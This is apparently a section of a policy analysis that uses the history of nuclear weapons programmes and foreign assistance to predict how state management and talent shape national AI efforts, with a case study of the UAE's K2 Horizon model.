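The Soviet Union and China are hard to reconcile with Hymans's argument. Fuhrmann describes both as neo-patrimonial when they got the bomb, yet the Soviet project was the second fastest in history. He accepts that respect for scientists makes projects efficient, but he doubts that this respect always comes from strong institutions. The United States had the fastest project, yet it scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough measure of institutions.

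Hymans replied in the same roundtable that "institutions are not destiny" and that unusual people such as Nie can sometimes overcome the strong tendencies institutions create. He also said that Maoist China's nuclear programme flourished when President Liu Shaoqi's faction, which favoured orderly administration, had the upper hand, and suffered when Mao's faction did. He had argued in *Botching the Bomb* that the Soviet bureaucracy was a variation on the Western European model and was good at large scientific projects.

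The reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. When a badly governed state succeeds, a historian can often find a protective manager or a sensible faction afterwards. Hymans measures institutions in his case studies by weighing many qualitative signs and the opinions of country specialists, and he concedes that other researchers would find this hard to repeat.

Hymans's numerical test is easy to repeat but, as he says, crude. After he corrected an error in the book, the correlation between the capacity index and project efficiency was −0.57, so the index accounts for about a third of the variation between projects. Fuhrmann lists ten states in the data with low scores. Four of them got the bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the other seven. Hymans would put India in the stronger group because it inherited a solid civil service from British rule,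 which makes the count three of nine against seven of eight. But the starting date alone sorts the projects about as well, since three of the ten later projects succeeded, compared with all seven earlier ones. There are too few cases to tell whether projects failed because of weak institutions or because of something else that changed around 1970.

South Africa's case supports Hymans on this point. Its programme started in 1974, had a high score on the index and took only five years. Pakistan and North Korea, which started at about the same time with low scores, took 18 and 29 years. South Korea, the only other late starter outside the low-scoring group, gave up after eight years.

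Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell, questioned whether political interference explained Iraq's lack of progress. Saddam left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. In Kampani's reading, Jafar was himself an authoritarian manager who stopped teams from sharing information and insisted on his own variant of electromagnetic separation when a proven design existed. Iraq also lacked technicians and had a weak industrial base. Scientists free of political interference can evidently still make bad decisions, and in a secret programme no outsider can correct them.

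Kampani also asked why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. If Saddam's rule ruined scientific work, it should have ruined these programmes too.

On the first point, Hymans replied that Saddam had always controlled his scientists, but that this control became suffocating only when Kamel arrived. He welcomed Kampani's summary that neo-patrimonial rule is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, although "necessary" seems too strong given South Korea. He did not explain why Iraq did better with missiles and chemical weapons, and agreed that researchers should compare technologies as well as countries. Perhaps mistakes did less harm in that work. Iraq had Soviet missiles to take apart and modify, for instance, but nobody would sell it a working nuclear bomb. If so, bad management would do the most harm where a team has to solve many new problems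 in a row.

North Korea has since become a harder case for Hymans's theory. He argued that badly governed states could build a bomb but would usually take much longer and fail more often, and the 29 years North Korea took fits this well. But in 2013 he also agreed that outsiders could remain sceptical that North Korea would improve its arsenal soon. By the end of 2017 it had tested an intercontinental missile and what was very probably a hydrogen bomb. Braut-Hegghammer attributes part of its success to self-reliance. She argues that states that have to do the work themselves may start with worse technology but are better prepared in the long run than states that buy it off the shelf.

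### Treaties, export controls and air strikes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and most states eventually promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Around the same time, supplier states began to restrict what they exported. A reader who knew nothing about management might well conclude that the treaty and the export restrictions caused the slowdown.

Hymans accepts that export controls and inspections closed the most direct routes to a bomb, but he thinks they became formidable too late to be the main reason nuclear weapons projects slowed down. Until the early 1990s, the export lists were short, governments enforced them half-heartedly, and inspectors behaved, in his phrase, "less like detectives" than "like tourists". Neither international inspectors nor Western intelligence agencies discovered Iraq's huge project until after the Gulf War, by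 which time the slowdown had been under way for at least 20 years.

This is a good argument against the idea that controls stopped these projects outright, but it is less convincing against the idea that they slowed them. Even a weak inspection system gives a state a reason to hide its work. A secret team cannot consult widely, and it may have to choose an inferior method because the best one is too visible. Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower route. Kampani points out that a secret project also escapes the institutions that normally check scientists' claims. Outside pressure may therefore have caused some of the mismanagement that Hymans attributes to the state itself.

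38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues instead that Israel's willingness to risk war stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran, while South Korea's refusal to risk it allowed North Korea to succeed. Hymans had already rejected this explanation for Iraq, because the 1981 strike turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated project and the American bombs of 1991 mostly missed the nuclear sites. Military force can explain why a project ended when it did, but not why Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium after nearly a decade of work that its enemies had hardly noticed.

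In 2012 Hymans advised outside powers not to intervene and to let Iran's leaders hinder their own nuclear programme. Iran still had no bomb in June 2026, as he would have expected, but Israel had attacked it in 2025 and 2026, so nobody can now separate the effect of the bombing from the effect of how Iran's leaders managed the programme.

### The prediction for AI programmes

If two states spend the same amount on AI, the one whose specialists can report failure and set the technical direction should get better results. This follows from Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer together, since specialists need freedom to choose a method and somebody competent needs to hear when it isn't working. The difference should be greater for harder tasks, but this is less certain because it rests mainly on the contrast between Iraq's nuclear project and its other weapons.

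Bad management should therefore do the most damage when training a large model, because a mistake may become obvious only after weeks of computing. Somebody must then be willing to stop the run, even if the ruler has already announced a launch date. An official like Kamel, who set impossible deadlines and changed the method halfway, could waste a cluster as badly as he wasted centrifuges.

A state can make fewer mistakes running downloaded weights than training a model from scratch, but Libya's experience suggests that a badly managed state might still leave chips in their boxes or let a data centre overheat. The room for error in post-training should fall between the two.

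Rulers can check AI work more easily than Saddam could check his physicists' work. He had no finished bomb to compare with theirs, but a minister can put the same questions to a domestic model and a free foreign one without understanding how either works. This should make a failing training project harder to hide. The minister still won't learn from the comparison why the model is poor or which specialist to believe about how to fix it, and a frightened team could pass off a lightly altered foreign model as its own.

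A shortage of specialists probably makes these problems worse. Libya kept employing scientists who stayed home from work, because it had nobody to replace them. A state with only one team of experienced AI researchers would be in a similar position, with no second team to check its work.

If a programme with frightened specialists and a meddling ruler trained a model as good as a freer programme's on the same budget, that would be evidence against the prediction that political interference hurts AI development. Somebody would have to judge the management before seeing the model. Otherwise it would be too easy to explain a success afterwards by finding an official who had shielded the specialists from politics, as General Nie Rongzhen did in China's nuclear weapons programme.

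## Does foreign help make weapons programmes succeed?

Several states that built nuclear weapons had help from abroad. France built a reactor and a plutonium plant for Israel, and China gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a weapon design. A state short of skilled people might therefore make up for the shortage by using another country's experts. Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of such help, and some think it can do more harm than good.

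### Twelve states that had help

The main statistical evidence that foreign help works comes from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009). Kroenig looked for countries that had received sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines as help with designing or building a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could make such material. The plant might enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. Ordinary reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles do not count.

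Kroenig gives four reasons to expect such help to matter. A proven design saves the recipient's engineers from inventing their own. The supplier's technicians bring tacit knowledge with them. Suppliers with a strategic interest often charge little or nothing. Finally, a programme that advances quickly gives other governments less time to stop it. In Israel's case, by the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had advanced, the United States had few options left.

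Twelve countries had received sensitive assistance by 2000.

| Recipient | Help began | Supplier | Help with | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, bomb design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, bomb design | 1990 |
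| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, bomb design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 |

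Eight of the twelve states that received sensitive nuclear assistance never got a bomb, though some of them may not have wanted one. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists 17 states that pursued a bomb between 1954 and 2009, including every recipient except Japan and Algeria. Four of the ten recipients on the list succeeded (40%). Of the seven states that tried without sensitive assistance, France, India and South Africa succeeded (43%).

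This count is too crude to settle the question, because it does not account for how poor or threatened each state was, or when the help arrived. For example, Egypt began asking for help in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union and China both refused. Kroenig says Egypt never got a bomb because nobody would help it, although his own list includes French help from 1980. Still, if the raw success rates are about equal, his finding of a large effect needs explaining.

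### An eightfold risk

Kroenig used a hazard model to study 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. A country's hazard is the chance that it will acquire a bomb in a given year if it doesn't already have one. Kroenig compared the hazard of countries that had already received sensitive assistance with that of countries that had not. The model adjusts for differences in income, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and trade, so the countries compared are otherwise as similar as the data permit.

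The coefficient for assistance is 2.093. This is a natural logarithm, and exp(2.093) is about 8.1, so a country that has received assistance has 8.1 times a similar unassisted country's yearly risk of getting a bomb, a rise of 711%. If the risk without help is 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk with help is about 8 in 1,000, or roughly 8% over ten years. Most recipients can therefore never get a bomb even when assistance raises the risk by several hundred per cent.

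An industrial base makes a much bigger difference. Kroenig counts a country as industrial if it produces its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Meeting both criteria raises the risk by 2,986%, to about 31 times that of a similar country that doesn't.

Most of the 156 countries never tried to build a bomb, and no amount of help would have given them one. Kroenig therefore ran the model again on the 18 states that had weapons programmes. Among these, assistance raises the risk by 338%, to about 4.4 times its level without assistance, and industry raises it by 2,546%. The 338% is the better estimate of the effect of help on a state that is already trying, but it is very imprecise: Kroenig's standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.1 times to about 17 times, or from almost no effect to a very large one.

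The model also assumes that the effects of help and industry multiply. Using the figures for all 156 countries, it gives a state with both about 250 times the risk of a similar state with neither (8.1 × 31), but that number depends on the assumption. Kroenig did not test whether help raises the risk as much for a state without industry as for one with it, so finding out requires looking at individual recipients.

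### Pakistan, Libya and the Khan network

Kroenig lists both Pakistan and Libya as having received foreign help with reprocessing, enrichment and a bomb design. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990, but Libya never built one.

Between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. Pakistan's engineers had already struggled for some years with the centrifuge plans A. Q. Khan had stolen. They could now learn from people who knew how to run such a plant, and the Chinese uranium meant they did not have to wait for their own.

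Libya bought its centrifuges from Khan's network, which also sold Pakistani technology to Iran and North Korea. Montgomery writes that customers received incomplete plans and used or broken parts, without quality control or the accompanying tacit knowledge. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had reason to blame his customers, but Libya's trouble with its own research reactor suggests that he was right about Libya.

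Pakistan and Libya differed in more than their workforces. Pakistan spent 18 years on its bomb, while Libya gave up about six years after Khan's help began. Montgomery also notes that Libya may have wanted a nuclear programme partly as something to bargain away.

Khan's other customers make a fairer comparison, since they dealt with the same seller. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was a poor design, but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. North Korea chose the better of the Pakistani designs and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably succeeding by 2009. So the customer that could make its own parts seems to have gained the most from the purchase. But North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium rather than uranium enriched in Khan's centrifuges, so it is generous to count the country as a success for foreign enrichment technology.

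Buying from Khan also exposed his customers to detection and sabotage. Their centrifuges all used the same parts, so an intelligence service that could recognise the parts could trace them to each customer. American and British agencies knew about the shipments to Libya by 2000, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it intercepted. Knowledge of the design also helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. Kroenig expects foreign help to protect a programme from outside pressure, as it did for Israel, but Khan's help left his customers more exposed to it.

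### Can help slow a programme down?

In a 2013 book chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, Montgomery argues that foreign help can set a programme back because a state that imports its technology has less chance to develop its own tacit knowledge. He found that states that succeeded without assistance took less time than those that succeeded with it.

A reviewer of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security* in Strategic Studies Quarterly objected that the book counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted. He wrote that all three programmes had roots in the wartime Allied project, through spying or participation. He is clearly right about the Soviet Union, which had papers from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and about Britain, which had scientists at Los Alamos.

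Accepting the objection narrows the gap between assisted and unassisted states but does not close it. On Hymans's dates, the four successful recipients of sensitive assistance took about 18 years on average, and the six other successful states took just under six. Moving the Soviet Union, Britain and France into the assisted group lowers its average to about 12 years, which is still twice the average for the remaining three states, the United States, India and South Africa. Kroenig also treats the Soviet, British and French programmes as unassisted. Reclassifying them would add successes to his assisted group and probably strengthen his result.

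A more serious problem is that weak programmes may be the ones that ask for help. If so, their poor results would not by themselves show that help does harm. Montgomery himself writes that the states that seek assistance are often the least well placed to receive it. Pakistan took 18 years with Chinese help, but it might have taken 25 without it, or never finished.

Kroenig and Montgomery could both be right if help allows some weak states to finish that would otherwise have failed. That would raise the number of successes and, because these states are slow, the average time to success. Better evidence that help can cause delay comes from within a single programme, Pakistan's, which lost years to Khan's stolen design.

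### Reactors, training and other civil help

Civil nuclear help is common, unlike sensitive assistance, and is probably closer to an ordinary commercial sale of AI chips, because the seller supplies general-purpose equipment and training for a peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to get a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for training scientists or supplying research reactors, so Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Miller cites a similar finding by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that states were more likely to seek weapons if they received technical aid with producing or processing nuclear fuel from the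 International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants.

Miller's own result points the other way. From 1954 to 2000, states that were running or building a nuclear power station had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20% for other states. These rates come from only about four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. Once Miller allowed for income and industry, the odds were 1.4 times as high with a power programme as without, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24 in the same model.

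Miller also asked whether states that were already pursuing a bomb did better if they had a nuclear energy programme. Four of the nine states with a programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium started building a power station there in 2002 but soon stopped. Counting North Korea as having a programme changes the success rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%, so Miller is right not to rely on them.

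Miller accepts that reactors provide skills and plutonium, but argues that they help weapons programmes so little because they also attract inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and because a state that imports its reactor fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, adds that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only states that joined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, so a later decision to build a bomb had more serious consequences.

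Civil help may also lead a programme's scientists to emigrate. Hymans argues in a *Security Studies* article on Yugoslavia that generous American, Soviet and European aid gave the country's scientists foreign contacts, and that such contacts make it easier to leave for richer countries. A talent-poor state that sends its few good engineers abroad for training risks losing them in the same way.

Fuhrmann and Miller partly measure different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a power station. Some governments may also have signed civil agreements because they were already interested in nuclear weapons. Kroenig separately tested the effect of foreign help with building reactors and found that recipients were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. It seems that nobody has established whether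 civil help makes proliferation more or less likely.

### What nine bombs can show

All these studies face selection effects, which arise when the countries that got a treatment already differed from those that did not. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains the problem using the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some countries joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons, so their later lack of a bomb is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Assigning membership at random would avoid this problem, but no government would agree to it.

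Selection can distort the measured effect of assistance in either direction. Weak states may be keener to ask for help, which would make it look less useful than it is. Suppliers may also prefer recipients that are serious about building a bomb, and help would then look more useful than it is. France and China did not give bomb designs to every state that asked. Kroenig found in earlier work that suppliers favour states with which they share an enemy, and a state with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to work hard on a bomb.

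In Kroenig's data, the countries that received assistance were very different from those that did not. Recipients met his industrial threshold in about 75% of the years after their first assistance, compared with 23% of the years for other countries. They were in a long-running rivalry in 76% of those years, compared with 27% for other countries. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching each assisted case with the most similar unassisted one and discarding the rest. The effect was larger in the matched data, at about 13 times the risk. Matching is sensible, but it can only equalise recorded factors, and the data set does not include a leader's determination or the quality of a country's physicists.

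The small number of cases is a more serious limit. Nine states acquired the bomb in the period Kroenig studies, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. He reports that the result holds if he removes any one of the three, but adds in a footnote that it loses statistical significance if he removes any two. His fullest model also has nine explanatory variables, about one for each state that acquired the bomb, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten events per variable. With so little data, the 711% shows only that help and success went together in three important cases, after roughly allowing for the obvious differences between states. It is not a reliable measure of how much the help mattered.

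In 2016, Mark Bell tested whether findings of this type hold up, using 31 variables that earlier studies had proposed as causes of proliferation. He ran many models with different combinations of the variables to see which effects persisted. He then fitted models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest, which helps detect models that fit only the cases they were built on. According to Solingen and Malnight's *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023), no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the models did little better on new cases than an extremely simple one.

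Bell did not rule out that the variables have an effect. Some may work indirectly, and others may be poor measures of what they stand for. Kaplow suspects that the causes have also changed since 1945, because nuclear technology became easier to obtain while the rules against using it grew stricter. But a government could not use these models to predict reliably whether its neighbour's latest purchase would lead to a bomb.

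Most states that received sensitive nuclear assistance never built a bomb, so assistance is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, at least if one follows Kroenig in not counting espionage as assistance, because India and South Africa built bombs without it. With only nine acquisitions to study, evidence on how much assistance helps, and which states it helps, has to come mainly from the histories of particular programmes.

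### Help with AI

Those histories fit the idea of absorptive capacity, since outside help seems to do more for a state the more capability it already has, and little for a state that has almost none. If the same is true of AI, a government with a few dozen people who have trained models before would gain a great deal from buying chips, while a government that signed the same contract without such people would get little beyond a data centre. Chips are closer to Khan's centrifuge parts than to China's enriched uranium, because the buyer still has to make something with them.

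There should be an exception when the supplier hands over a working product and stays to run it, as Chinese technicians did at Pakistan's enrichment plant. In AI, this could be a foreign company that installs a finished model on the buyer's machines, adapts it to the buyer's purpose and keeps its own engineers there to run it. The state could then have a capability that its own people could not have built and might not be able to maintain. The historical support for this exception is weaker than it looks, because Pakistan and Israel both had capable scientists when help arrived, and no supplier has ever run an entire bomb programme for a state without such scientists. Downloaded weights are an intermediate case, since they are a working product but come without anyone to run it.

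As with Khan's sales, the most informative way to check the prediction would be to compare several customers who bought much the same package from one AI supplier, after recording how many experienced people each had at the start. If their results were about equal, local expertise would matter less for AI than it did for centrifuges.

A state that relies on foreign experts because it lacks its own has to keep its supplier. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme from 1958 to 1960, and China tested a bomb four years after the help ended because it had scientists who could finish the work. A state that had bought its AI programme as a complete service would have nobody to take over when the foreign engineers left.

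## Buying chips and training a model

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has trained K2 Horizon, a language model with 375 billion weights, from scratch. It has published the weights, the training data, the code and the logs of what went wrong, and its K2 Team describes the work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The UAE is rich but has relatively few AI researchers, so the model is unusually good evidence of what a state can do with bought chips. It also helps test the prediction that training a model would disappoint buyers more than running someone else's.

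### The size of the job

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. K2 Horizon saves compute by using only about 23.6 billion of its weights on each token. Its main training run used 15.1 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch, took about as many operations (it has 33 billion active weights and was trained on some 10 trillion fragments of text). *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of government-backed projects, records that the main run lasted about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s, a successor to the H100. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $8 million at most. The chips would draw about a million watts, a hundredth of the power used in the largest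 runs.

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than K2 Horizon did. In January 2025 the United States published a rule, since withdrawn, that would have put the weights of some closed models under export control. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times what K2 Horizon took. But a rich state can easily afford a run of K2 Horizon's size, and so can many others. The need for experienced people is harder to quantify and varies a good deal from step to step.

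### From the data centre to the finished model

A buyer can contract out almost all the work on power, cooling and buildings. Abu Dhabi's government has a cloud with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to CNAS, Oracle operates it and Deloitte implemented it, on infrastructure from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. But even a wealthy buyer cannot do this quickly. Paul Bloch, whose company sells data storage to G42, told Semafor in May 2026 that the UAE's bottlenecks included chips, suitable data centres, power and people who know how to deploy the equipment. He said a large installation that had cost $100 million five months earlier probably now cost $200 million to $250 million.

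The chips also need a very fast network, because the model is too large for any single chip and the chips must constantly exchange results. K2 Horizon's engineers split each layer of the model among the eight H200s inside a server, where the connections are fastest, and gave each server different text to work on. A supplier can install such a network, and the K2 Team has published the software that divides up the work. A buyer can also train a model without owning any machines. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre, trained its Falcon models on Amazon's infrastructure.

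A state can download some of its training data, but preparing the data still takes skill. About 10 trillion of the text fragments (tokens) K2 Horizon was trained on were synthetic, or written by AI models, including worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. A newcomer who trains on such text has less to discover, because it benefits from some of the work of whoever built those models. K2 Horizon's team still had to choose a mixture of web text, code and synthetic text, and did so by forecasting how well a full-size model trained on each mixture would score.

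Developers choose some training settings by running small experiments. One such setting is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights. The K2 Team began with roughly the batch size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a published recipe. It compared a scaled-down version with a batch half as large on three small models. The smaller batch cut the error on the training text by about 3% to 5%, but on fresh text the gain was about 1% or less, and one model did slightly worse. The team halved the batch size. A novice could have run this experiment from the published instructions, but deciding what to do with such a mixed result takes some judgement.

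K2 Horizon's main run consisted of 450,000 adjustments to the model, or steps. Sometimes the model's error jumped suddenly, and the software usually dealt with this by reloading the latest saved copy. In 40 cases the run had to go back further. Around step 199,555, for example, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software reloaded a copy from step 199,500, and the error jumped again in nearly the same place. Several more attempts failed the same way until the team went back to step 196,000. The problem returned a little later, and the software reloaded the same copy more than forty times before an earlier copy got the run past it. The engineers had set no limit on reloads so that a person would notice the repeats and decide how far to go back.

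Deciding how far to roll back takes practical judgement, but each mistake wastes little compute. The deepest rollback repeated 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the run. If all 40 rollbacks had been as deep, they would have repeated about 37% of it. A rich but inexperienced team could therefore roll back too far every time and use extra compute to repeat the steps. Extra chips help less with a mistake that may go unnoticed until the run is over, such as a poor choice of data.

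Post-training took 13.3 days. The team trained five versions of the model for different kinds of work, such as web search and office tasks, merged them within minutes, and corrected the remaining weaknesses with further examples. The smaller models had more problems. Training on mathematics made the smallest one's answers too uniform for it to keep learning, so the team alternated mathematics with programming. Two others tended to get stuck repeating themselves and needed an extra stage of training. Outsiders can supply practice tasks and graders, but someone has to notice and fix failures like these. The comparison with centrifuges fits this stage well because a new attempt takes only days.

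Anyone can score a model on public tests, but the scores can mislead. Partway through a later stage of training, one of the small K2 Horizon models dropped about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school mathematics, while its training error looked normal. Both scores had recovered by the next check. A nervous team under government scrutiny might have abandoned this healthy run.

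The K2 Team was open about its failures, which fits the prediction that specialists who can report failure get better results. But failures are easier to admit once a project has succeeded.

### Can more chips replace researchers?

Repeating part of a run is a small example of compute making up for inexperience. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it is the same for every mix of compute and researchers, research output F is

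F = [γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input largely makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose a state has ten times the compute of a normal laboratory but a tenth of its researchers, and compute and researchers have equal weight (K = 10, L = 0.1, γ = 0.5). If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, then r is −1 and the state's output is 1/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10), or about a fifth of the normal laboratory's. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5 and the state's output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √0.1)², or about three times the normal laboratory's.

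| Elasticity σ | Output (normal laboratory = 1) |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 2.58 | 3.5 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 0.5, buying more chips would barely help the state, because even an unlimited supply would only raise its output from 0.198 to 0.2. If σ is 2, the state could match the normal laboratory's output with less than three times the laboratory's compute.

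Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing AI research would run short of compute for testing their ideas, but σ also matters to a state that is short of researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. Using this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

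Their alternative model counts experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment has to be reasonably large compared with the model it is meant to improve, so experiments need more compute as models grow. The price of an experiment therefore rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

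The two estimates disagree because they count different things. By one estimate, the chips would give the state in the example 3.5 times a normal laboratory's research output, and by the other, 0.1 times.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is closer. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company and year, and their headcounts include product and operations staff. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year. It came from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. In the alternative model, this assumption practically fixes the number of experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong.

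Both estimates also come from companies with plenty of talent, and the formula treats all staff as equally skilled. If a state has ten times a normal laboratory's compute but no researchers, the formula with σ at 2 still gives 2.5 times the laboratory's output, which is absurd because chips that nobody programs produce nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour and experimental compute as separate bottlenecks, which is probably a safer way to think about a state with very few researchers.

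How much a state can do with extra chips also depends on its target. It needs larger experiments every year to match the frontier, as in the alternative model, but not to reach a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper as prices fall. It can also copy published methods, as the K2 Team did, and skip much of the research that the formula measures.

Companies with plenty of chips provide a rougher test of whether compute is enough. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht observes that xAI now rents out compute to Anthropic and that Meta's laboratory suffers from internal conflict. He had earlier named xAI as the one possible exception to the pattern of failed attempts to catch up. Both companies can afford well-known researchers as well as chips, so even having both does not guarantee a place at the frontier.

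### What national programmes have produced

The UAE had trained models from scratch before K2 Horizon. The Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-H1 in six sizes of up to 34 billion weights. The largest matched or beat models of up to 70 billion weights, according to the newsletter *Google’s AlphaEarth remakes satellite mapping*. In December 2025 the K2 Team published *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model that approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Horizon's engineers built on that project's training software and copied its system for catching sudden errors, so they had useful practice before they attempted a model of 375 billion weights. K2 Think, another MBZUAI model, is an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, so it is not evidence of the ability to train a model from scratch.

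In the K2 Team's own tests, K2 Horizon came first or second on most programming and multi-step computer tasks against four open models released around the same time, including China's GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers choose which tests to publish, but the model also scored well with an outside tester, Artificial Analysis. Its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model 31 points on an overall index, compared with a median of 18 for similar models.

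The best closed models are still far ahead of K2 Horizon. When the K2 Team asked eleven models to find known problems in mathematics papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them and K2 Horizon found 35.7%.

A state with a small pool of researchers trained K2 Horizon, a model that competes with good open models from China and the United States, using an amount of compute that many governments could buy. This is a better result than one would expect from the history of fighter aircraft. It suggests that learning to train a respectable model is much easier than learning to train a leading one. The evidence is still not strong enough to refute the prediction about training, because the team had already trained a large model, the university recruits abroad, and K2 Horizon is not close to the frontier.

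K2 Horizon is also only about as good as models that the UAE could have downloaded for free. Training it gave the country an experienced team and full control over a model's contents, but probably little dangerous capability that was not already available. That control is useful for tasks such as adapting the model to Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that its Arabic model scores 9 to 35 points higher in Arabic than the K2 Horizon models it was built from.

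Saudi Arabia's programme is harder to judge because so much of it is still a plan. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, is waiting for most of its chips, so it is too early to tell whether it also lacks the people to use them. Humain has a chatbot, and the kingdom announced a deal for 18,000 Nvidia chips in May 2025, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain said in November 2025 it would buy 600,000. The programme that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 covers about 27,000, less than 5% of that number, and large-scale deployment is due to start in mid-2027.

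Unlike the UAE, India has many AI researchers but is short of compute. Stanford HAI's dataset lists about sixteen times as many leading AI authors and inventors in India as in the UAE. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, reports that the UAE has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, while India's sovereign AI sector has raised about $5.5 billion across 1,700 firms. India's national computing facility had 38,000 chips in early 2026, all from American companies. The first section of one Emirati project, Stargate UAE, should hold more chips than that if it fits as many per megawatt as Humain plans to.

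India has produced its own language models, notably Sarvam, which schools and health services use in Indian languages, but like the UAE it has not reached the frontier. The comparison cannot show whether chips or people matter more, because the two countries have different goals. Serving speakers of all 22 national languages is a high priority for India's government, and a model can do that well while scoring poorly on programming. Joshi concludes that neither country can be fully independent and that both should manage their dependence. G42 is to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, which would give India compute and the UAE a foothold in a very large market.

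South Korea is a closer technical match. Its consortium, which included two leading universities and a chip company, finished A.X K1 in a project of about four months. The UAE carried out a training run of about the same size, so it evidently had the minimum skill for the task.

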